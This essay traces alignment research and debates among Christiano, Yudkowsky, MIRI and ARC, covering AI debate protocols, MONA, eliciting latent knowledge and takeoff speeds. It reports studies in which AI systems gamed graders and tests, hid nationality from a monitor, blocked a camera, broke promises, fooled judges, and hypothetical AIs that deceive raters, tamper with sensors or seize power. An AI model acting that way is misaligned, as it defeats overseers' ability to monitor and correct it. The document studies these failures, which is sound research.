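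Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, because a judge could learn that testing for factors is far easier than finding them. The physics questions worried them more, because they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they had been studying. To construct one, the dishonest debater chooses a plausible subclaim that would be true if the false answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. After doing this many times, the debater has enough false but reasonable-sounding premises to support almost anything.

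Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate, and called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". They now expected that they could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. For example, an experienced engineer may rightly sense that a design will fail but be unable to give a layperson a short proof.

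Here Christiano's own experiments counted against his plan. Irving and others had raised the general difficulty several years earlier. Yudkowsky came closest to predicting it with his point about the Rubik's Cube program, that it is hard to check that something is absent. Each step in the RSA argument is a claim that something is absent. But Yudkowsky was concerned with hidden side effects, and his 2018 notes did not describe this failure.

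### What theorems can guarantee

Irving, who debated Yudkowsky in August 2026, also worked on a response to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
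3. Alice picks a subclaim and may say that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim in turn.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains when Bob's figures are wrong in the direction she named, and loses when they are wrong in the other.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor, and claims that all ten are empty. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't tell which of his figures to challenge.

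The theorem depends on how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100.

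For a debate with *d* rounds after the opening question, the theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable argument, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here *p* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error.

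Alice therefore has to be right to earn the full payoff, and Bob needs only moderately more computation than she does, though in practice this could still be a lot. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, the reward for honesty is 1/4,096, so Bob has to keep η well below that, and his computation grows with 1/η². It also grows by a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Three of the co-authors later found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in the theorem's first version.

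The protocol rejects sound arguments that are fragile, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, but by Christiano's standards it also makes the AI less competitive, since a rival AI could act on those arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to pursue. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most do not. At least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

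If every subclaim splits into 99 more, there are 970,299 claims three levels down. With ρ at 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one in a single debate, and he would have a 99% chance of catching Alice in about 300 debates. Honesty is now the best strategy on each question, whereas the 2025 theorem showed this only on average over many questions.

Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that treats human judgment purely as a source of answers needs at least about ρ^*d* queries to find the flaw. Long, fragile arguments therefore still take many queries to check under any such protocol, which largely confirms what Barnes and Christiano concluded from their experiments in 2020. To need fewer queries, researchers would have to use some structure in how people judge.

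None of these guarantees covers what else a debater does while giving correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzed an earlier protocol in which a debater reports a probability at every step and loses if caught outside a small margin of error. Within that margin, the debater can shade its reports up or down to convey information about an unrelated matter. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even though the verdict is right. Adding a check for persistent shading reduces the problem but gives the verifier more work. The result is about a mathematical model, not trained AIs, but it is an instance of the difficulty Yudkowsky called "X and only X" in 2018.

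### Debates between real models

Experiments with language models have used simpler forms of debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. About half the judges started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in turns of up to 100 words, and the judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

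Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, as Christiano would have hoped, but they still chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes false. Amplification would eventually rely on AI helpers for most of this judging, and AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

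*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences, based on coding and logic problems. Debate helped a weak AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

These experiments did not train the debaters to win. Training matters for the dispute because Yudkowsky expected powerful optimization to find whatever the overseer would approve by mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a mild case of this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the scores.) They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training,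 the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and perfect checking. More importantly, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not fall after its peak the way it did without a critic. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, an extra round of debate made up for the difference.

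But in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict it. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Christiano had said in 2015 that his approach would work only if the AI could not corrupt the review. In both experiments the AI did corrupt it, and Kenton's shows that a simple rule can prevent this, at least when the judge is only somewhat weaker than the AI it judges.

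### Approval for one step at a time

The closest test of Christiano's 2014 proposal came from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cite it as a forerunner with a similar aim. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA train an agent to maximize different quantities at each step:

- **Ordinary training:** the reward for this step plus the rewards expected from all later steps.
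- **MONA:** the reward for this step plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

A MONA agent can still follow a long plan, but only because the overseer can see the point of each step. It gains nothing from a step that sets up a trick for later. The researchers compared the two methods in three environments.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward if the code passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

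In the second, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this. The MONA agent's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

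The third was a grid on which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, for almost 2 points. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

These results support Christiano's 2014 argument that an agent judged on its current action would not try to influence its later ratings. They also support his admission that such an agent can be no better than its overseer's understanding allows. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts first took for a blunder. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance. Some of the lost ability can be recovered, since people can often recognize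 a good plan they could not have made. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, because the risks from those systems were still limited.

The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. In one test on the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the agent's summaries. The agent quickly learned to signal nationality to that model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and examines how to construct approval, a question Farquhar and colleagues had left open.

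MONA also does not address single actions that the overseer wrongly approves. For instance, a dialogue agent trained this way could still flatter its users. The experiments therefore do not address Yudkowsky's 2015 objection about an overseer approving extreme proposals by mistake.

### Whether training teaches a model to please its grader

MONA removes one incentive to cheat, but it doesn't settle what an agent learns to care about. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety research organization Apollo Research studied whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader will reward. The two usually look the same, because graders are meant to reward what developers want.

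To separate them, the researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

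They did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The table shows the share of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap also widened on a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. In further tests, the invented documents concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law as training went on. Its behavior changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the trend was not simply due to later versions learning the documents better.

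Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests showed the same tendency. One of them, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Another, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run, and most of the tasks were short.

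Both sides had warned that a trained system might not pursue the aim its makers intended. The late version of o3 fits that warning, but it fits the comparison with evolution less well, because it had become more responsive to the grader that scored it, while humans mostly do not pursue what evolution selected them for. It resembles an approval-directed agent with the wrong overseer, an automated grader instead of a thoughtful person. Højmark and colleagues could not tell whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In either case, its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, and amplification needs helpers that stay honest when nobody is grading them.

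## 2018 to 2021: Christiano's turn to worst-case research

On 1 February 2018, six weeks before Yudkowsky wrote up his objections to amplification, Christiano published a post about a weakness in his plan. Training makes a system do well on average, but a powerful system that fails badly even once may do irreversible damage. He thought this was one of the most likely reasons prosaic alignment might be impossible. By the end of 2021 he was judging every alignment method, including amplification, by whether he could tell a believable story in which it went disastrously wrong.

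### Searching for the input that causes a disaster

Christiano wanted to rule out only what he called malign failures, in which an AI uses its intelligence to do harm. A translation program that gets a word wrong has failed benignly, but the failure is malign if it misstates a contract so that its user signs away control of a server. A small error can also lead to a malign failure. If an AI guesses slightly wrong about what a person wants, and then searches every strategy for the one that best fits the guess, it may choose a plan that works against the person. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigibility would prevent this, but he called the hope highly speculative.

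Christiano considered the three techniques he soon mentioned in his replies to Yudkowsky: adversarial training, verification and transparency. The weakness of adversarial training is that each new failure may be harder to find than the last. He supposed, for illustration, that finding the *N*th failure takes 2*ᴺ* seconds. The twentieth would then take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce failures that the testers never find.

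Verification requires a definition of catastrophe, and Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer to provide it. Engineers would then prove that a fast model never does anything the slow model would classify as catastrophic. A commenter expected such a proof to need orders of magnitude more queries than training. Christiano replied that the proof might add little overhead if avoiding catastrophe is easy and the task uses nearly all of the model's capacity.

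To illustrate transparency, Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans solve everything they are given, so behavioral tests reveal nothing wrong. If the aliens could read minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to be killed otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape. He warned that engineers who retrain a model whenever they see a dangerous thought in it may remove only the thoughts they can read. He wanted them to treat even one visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods.

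Christiano still looked to amplification to provide an overseer smarter than the model. In an online comment, Yudkowsky again doubted that the process could get started, arguing that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

Work associated with MIRI built on Christiano's suggestion to make the adversary's job easier by allowing it a wider range of attacks. Suppose a model would misbehave only after seeing next year's newspapers. Testers can't produce those newspapers, but they might describe the situation and ask what the model would do in it. Hubinger developed this approach in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), and warned that rewarding a model for acceptable behavior gives only a weak guarantee, which holds on average but not in situations unlike the model's training. A model that plans internally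 may also be prone to inner misalignment.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

In 2020 Christiano described a problem that would remain even if amplification worked as intended. Suppose engineers train a model to predict what Alice will say. They can check its predictions against what she says. To predict her well, the model probably has to represent what she is thinking, but the engineers can't check claims about her thoughts. Christiano called such information inaccessible. His other examples included how much money a person really has, as opposed to what their bank statement shows.

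If the engineers then train the model to report Alice's thoughts, it may learn to translate its internal representation of her into words, or it may learn to give whatever answer will please its trainers. The second policy will pass any check the trainers can devise, and it may be simpler to learn, because a capable model can already predict what they will think.

Christiano thought safe AI could not stay competitive without inaccessible information. He compared an organization that lacked it to a company that makes every decision by running trials on easily measured quantities. The company's code would become impossible to maintain and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because the trials measure neither maintainability nor goodwill. An AI with some other aim might not have this handicap. Helping people flourish requires knowing whether they are flourishing, which is hard to check, whereas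 an AI that wants paperclips only needs to count them. The danger does not depend on any one quantity being measurable, because almost any measurable long-term goal would give an AI a reason to gain influence.

Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, since they would eventually require knowledge that no amount of divided-up reasoning could produce. He now thought he was closing in on one of the obstructions he had written about in 2016. In the comments, he said he had not grown more pessimistic. He said he was trying to identify the hard cases and still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up.

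One reader thought that a tradeoff between safety and performance was probably unavoidable, and hoped instead for a period when only safe AI was deployed and people could use it to set up defenses. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act. Christiano described MIRI's approach to the problem as despair, combined with the hope of finding another way to produce powerful AI.

### The method

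Christiano set out his way of working in 2021. He wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. The method also had to be competitive. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Propose a training method that might produce a capable, aligned AI.
2. Look for a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or one that can't compete.
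3. If there is a story, add detail until it either contradicts something known about the world or still holds together.
4. If it holds together, change the method or discard it, and start again.
5. If nobody can find a story, specify the method more exactly, which makes failures easier to find. If it survives even then, build it and test it.

Failure could also be useful to Christiano. If every method broke for the same reason, he would have a simple hard case that explained why alignment might be impossible.

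Christiano wanted a method that would work whatever neural networks turn out to learn, so one story about a possible network that breaks a method was enough to reject it. Computer scientists reason the same way when they reject an algorithm because of one graph on which it runs too slowly. An experiment could show that the failure does not happen in an existing model, but not that it will never happen in a stronger one. Christiano did not conclude that a rejected method would fail in practice. He thought that AI trained on human ratings would probably learn to deceive its raters eventually, but said it might take a long time.

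He illustrated the procedure with a method in which people, helped by AI, search for a model of the world that they can understand and that predicts as well as the machine's own. The method fails in a story where the machine simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions directly off the simulated computer. Explaining how the atoms relate to people and objects would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves the explanation out. Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer. But the method still failed in a revised version that avoided this problem, in which the machine's concepts are merely unfamiliar.

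Some people objected that real networks don't work in such tidy ways. Christiano answered that a technique that fails when a network works in a simple way is unlikely to succeed when it works in a complicated one. He put the chance of finding a method that nobody could break at 25 to 50%. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to continue side by side.

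In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI doubling human productivity and AI making human labor obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it would take only a month. The worst case was more pressing because, even on Christiano's slower timeline, researchers would have little time to replace a method that stopped working soon after AI passed human ability.

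### The diamond in the vault

The fullest example of the method was *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Christiano now worked. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecast videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they like. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people might approve one that lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, because its video would look perfect.

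The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it could not have forecast the video. So the engineers add a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts what the predictor knows into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, they answer as follows:

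| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the third case separates them, and people can't label such cases correctly because the picture misleads people too. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator even has an advantage because it reproduces those mistakes.

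The post *elk shaving* asked how trusting the reporter's "no" differs from simply trusting the AI not to deceive anyone. Christiano and colleagues asked for much less. They wanted true answers to plain questions about the world, such as where the diamond is, and did not need the AI to explain its aims. They were also looking for a form of training that would produce the translator, rather than proposing to take the answers on trust.

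One proposal was to use amplification or debate, so that people with AI assistants would learn much more about the world and could then label cases that had fooled them before. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the assistants would be honest and would work as well as anyone could hope, and the proposal still failed. The assistants learn by something like science, through arguments and experiments that people can follow, while the predictor learns by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network to fit its data. There is no reason why both should need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. Teaching people everything the vault's AI has learned might therefore take far more computation than training that AI, which would make the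 safe version uncompetitive. If people learn less than that, a reporter that simulates the best-informed human passes every test, then fails when the AI exploits some physical effect that no human understands.

Another proposal used the order of the predictor's computation. If the predictor computes events one after another and produces the video last, a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. A human simulator can't answer until the video is complete, because a clue may appear near the end, such as a tear in a fake screen in front of the camera. So the engineers penalize a reporter for all the computation done before it answers, including the predictor's.

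In the counterexample, a thief rigs the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged it, the predictor may not yet have computed whether he will steal the diamond, but it can already infer that no human will believe he did. Suppose a reporter answers "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It finishes before the honest reporter, and its answer may be false. If this shortcut ever saved computation during training, the penalty would favor the dishonest reporter.

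Christiano and colleagues tried several other penalties, and none worked in every case they could imagine. They did not think they were stuck, because some of the penalties made it harder for the simulator to succeed. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem had a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. He and his colleagues also noted that a solution alone would not stop a system that behaved well in training from seizing power later, though they expected similar techniques to help.

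The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then ran a contest for new ideas. One idea, described in *ELK prize results*, was to compare a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The videos are identical, so a human simulator gives the same answers in both, and training could reward reporters whose answers differ. ARC later took a different approach to the same vault example in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A reviewer of *ARC's first technical report*, the 2021 announcement of the work, later wrote that the problem was still open as far as they knew.

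### How much came from MIRI

MIRI had been interested in this problem long before Christiano took it up, and its 2015 example of a machine told to make diamond was an early version. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that anyone who finds the problem important should give MIRI's researchers "significant epistemic credit". They said Yudkowsky had discussed essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator, though he was more concerned with errors in the training data. In the discussion of the announcement, a participant defending a related counterexample recalled first seeing it in MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda.

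They also related their procedure to a 2015 essay by Yudkowsky on foreseeing difficulties. They were more interested than he was in the daily process of research, and more willing to use strange counterexamples. They did not claim that their method was necessary for aligning powerful AI.

All this shows that MIRI reached these ideas first, but not that it changed Christiano's mind. The clearest evidence of persuasion concerns only one idea, the implicit ensemble of predictors, which Christiano gave up partly because of arguments from people at MIRI. He told Yudkowsky that he had lost faith in it since their last discussion and had become more optimistic about verification and transparency. He had already dropped the idea in the February 2018 post, so Yudkowsky's March notes cannot have been the reason, although their earlier conversations may have been.

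According to Christiano and colleagues, he began with the possibility that training might produce a capable agent with its own aims. He looked for a way to learn what such an agent knows without building it, and found that people might be unable to understand that knowledge once they had it. In his account of these later steps, Christiano does not mention being persuaded by a critic, though MIRI had long stressed the danger he began with. In 2021 he described much of his progress over the previous decade as rediscovering for himself things other people already knew.

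Christiano's experience with amplification and debate also influenced the change. The 2021 work lists the obfuscated arguments he found with Barnes as one of the obstacles, but they can't have started the change, because the post on inaccessible information came first. By 2021 he thought the most severe difficulties were those that remain even if amplification and debate succeed.

The spread of training on human ratings, which Christiano had worked on at OpenAI, may also have influenced his change of direction. In his 2021 account of his worst-case method, a simple system trained this way was the first example he showed could fail. But he did not give the growing use of such training as a reason for the change, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

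### "Incredibly complicated schemes"

MIRI's researchers did not think the new direction brought Christiano much closer to a solution. In his 2022 essay *Death With Dignity*, quoted in *elk shaving*, Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working before the AI company DeepMind destroyed the world. A participant in the discussion of ARC's work understood MIRI to be quite skeptical that a worst-case solution existed. MIRI was then trying to encourage people to develop AI that thinks more like humans, which would make its knowledge easier to extract.

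In July 2022 Soares reviewed several research programs and argued that most of them did not address what he saw as a central difficulty. He expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly work far beyond the situations it was trained on. He argued that its alignment would not extend in the same way, and that many of the properties that had kept it safe would probably break.

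The argument raises two problems for ARC's reporter. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as humans gained most of their technological knowledge through culture, with little change in their genes. A reporter trained to read what gradient descent put into the network might then be unable to read what the AI had since learned for itself. Second, Soares expected the reporter's own abilities to "fall off a cliff" just as the AI's increased sharply.

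Christiano replied in the comments that he thought the point about the cliff either meant that ARC might not be able to solve its problem or repeated the point about gradient descent, which implied that the reporter would have to keep up with the AI's other ways of learning. He found the discussion too vague to help him understand why Soares thought the problem was hard, but acknowledged that Soares could fairly say the same about ARC's hopes for solving it.

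Christiano also guessed that Soares was using much the same method of proposals and counterexamples, only less formally, and had made a mistake because such reasoning is difficult. He couldn't tell, because Soares did most of that reasoning in private. Christiano had spent years around MIRI and suspected that he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it, but he still could not reconstruct the argument that ARC's approach would fail.

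## Late 2021: the MIRI conversations

To put more of its reasoning on record, MIRI set up channels on Discord, a chat service, where Yudkowsky argued about AI between September and November 2021 with Christiano, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and several others. MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and early 2022. The introduction to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* describes them as informal and largely unedited, because MIRI wanted to give readers a fairly unfiltered sample of the debate. The participants spend much of their time discovering that they have misunderstood each other. Yudkowsky asked readers not to treat any single point as his main argument, because he had tailored each reply to the person he was talking to.

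### Plans that could change the world

Ngo agreed that people would struggle to align an arbitrarily capable AI. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he expected AIs to do most of the work at some point, including alignment research. Yudkowsky thought any AI able to help that much would already be too dangerous. He expected, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had AI they could scale to a lethal level, and he thought one of those groups would have to carry out a pivotal act in that time.

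Yudkowsky said that every pivotal act that seemed workable to him required a powerful process that searches through possible futures and picks the actions that score best. He called this consequentialism, and thought the search was dangerous no matter who carried out the resulting plan. For example, an AI might design microscopic machines and give people megabytes of instructions for assembling them. No person could check what all the instructions were for, so people who followed them would bring about whatever outcome the search was optimizing for.

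Soares compared such a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, and so must refocus when it meets fog and change direction when it meets a mirror. Programmers who shut the AI down interfere with the plan as fog does, and programmers who try to change its aim interfere as a mirror does. Engineers who want corrigibility are asking for a system that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves.

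Ngo thought an AI might understand the world far better than people do and still have little interest in changing it. Evolution selected humans for things like taking over their tribe, and hardly at all for doing science, so he expected engineers to build an AI as good at science as Einstein well before they built one comparably good at seizing power. He also pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning but barely pursued goals.

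Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He thought that if a computer-checkable proof of one hard theorem would save the world, a shallow system with a vast memory and a deep search might be able to produce it. But he did not think solving alignment resembled proving a theorem. He thought asking for great scientific ability without the ability to take over was like training a system to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. Ngo asked what the two abilities had in common, and Yudkowsky answered that he had not had much luck explaining that to anyone.

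This left Ngo unsure whether "consequentialism" was precise enough to predict anything, and he asked what it had correctly predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He considered his idea closer to probability theory than to Newton's theory of gravity, which people trusted partly because it led them to Neptune. They trust probability theory for other reasons. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the idea was well defined, as the use of calculus in mechanics is. The objection is strong because Yudkowsky was using the idea to rule out whole classes of safe systems, and an outsider could not check where it applied.

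Shah accepted that plans with a very large effect require this kind of reasoning, and that people would build AI capable of it. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky, for three reasons:

- **Partial measures may last long enough.** If an AI only proposes plans, a lethal plan has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. That raises the level of intelligence at which the AI becomes lethal, perhaps beyond the level needed for a pivotal act.
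- **The search may have an acceptable aim.** Shah saw a real chance that training would produce a good enough goal without much special effort.
- **People may hold back.** He expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI whose plans are too weak to do great harm in human hands is also too weak to save anyone, which makes it "strategically isomorphic to a rock". Ngo and Shah's position depended on there being a range of abilities in which AI is already very useful but not yet lethal. Nobody in the conversations could show how wide that range was. Even if it exists, people can use it only if AI takes long enough to pass through it.

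### What Christiano meant by a slow takeoff

Christiano had defined his position on takeoff speed in a February 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over a full four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and in the conversations Christiano put actual growth at 3 to 4%. A "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic growth in history, and it would begin before anyone had built a superintelligence.

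A comment under *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows when this would happen in a simple model. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the total develops like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 4 | 104 |
| 3 | 11 | 111 |
| 4 | 33 | 133 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | 300 | 400 |

Total output first doubles within one year between years 5 and 6. It almost doubled over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, so this takeoff is slow. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by about 13% in the previous four years, apart from ordinary growth, so the takeoff would be fast.

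Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, compared this kind of pattern with economic history. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. He did not count this as a sudden acceleration, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen.

Yudkowsky disliked the measure. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that even very capable AI would not double the economy first, because regulation holds back so much of it. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day but wait years for permission to sell it. Christiano replied that growth could come from factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and that it was improbable that every country would refuse to build them. He also expected AI companies to attract trillions of dollars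 well before the end, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, AI could improve smoothly for years without meeting Christiano's definition. The definition therefore combines a claim about technology with a claim about how quickly society would adopt it. Christiano said he had mainly learned from the conversation that Yudkowsky did not expect an unknown team to appear with an AI that earned a fortune, though Yudkowsky thought one might appear with an AI that ended the world.

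### Crowded fields and sudden jumps

Christiano's case for gradual progress starts with economic incentives. He argues that when a technology is valuable, many people work on it and soon find the easy improvements. The remaining improvements are mostly small, so each new system is only somewhat better than the one before. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone else to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over.

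He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. At some point, people working with AI will make progress twice as fast as people alone. If that first doubling of speed takes a year, the next might take six months and the one after that three. The times add up to

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months,

so even a process that ends in an explosion would give about two years' warning. Christiano saw no reason why AI should overtake human researchers only once it was doubling its ability every ten seconds. It should overtake them when it was about as fast as they were.

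Yudkowsky called it a "massively invalid reasoning step" to infer a small difference in effects from a small difference in design. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron produces on average *k* new ones. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons, almost certainly none are left after 10,000 generations when *k* is 0.999, but there are about 22 million when *k* is 1.001. An engineer could make that change by moving a control rod slightly. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to have a similar threshold, and thought that AI with mediocre powers of self-improvement might precede the dangerous kind by a month or even an hour.

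The two sides also argued over particular cases:

| Case | Why Yudkowsky saw a jump | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | It broke the trend in Go playing while adding little to existing AI techniques. | Christiano: a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. Powerful AI will be a crowded field long before it arrives. |
| The Wright brothers | Their machine flew, and earlier ones did not. | Cotra: aircraft changed travel only after decades of investment. |
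| Humans and chimpanzees | A few genetic changes led from toolmaking to spaceships. | Christiano: evolution was not selecting for useful technology, whereas engineers will be. |
| Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model | It appeared suddenly at a high level. | Christiano: it was a much better demonstration but still not useful, and would improve in small steps. |

Cotra took Christiano's view to be that AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight, in early systems such as GPT-1, and was now in the decades of investment that followed. Yudkowsky thought the decisive invention might come from outside the crowded part of the field. The Wright brothers were not at the center of spending on transport, and the first atomic pile was not at the center of military research. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford who also took part, considered large algorithmic jumps very rare in computer science,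 so he thought it would take an extra coincidence for one to arrive just as AI began to speed up its own development.

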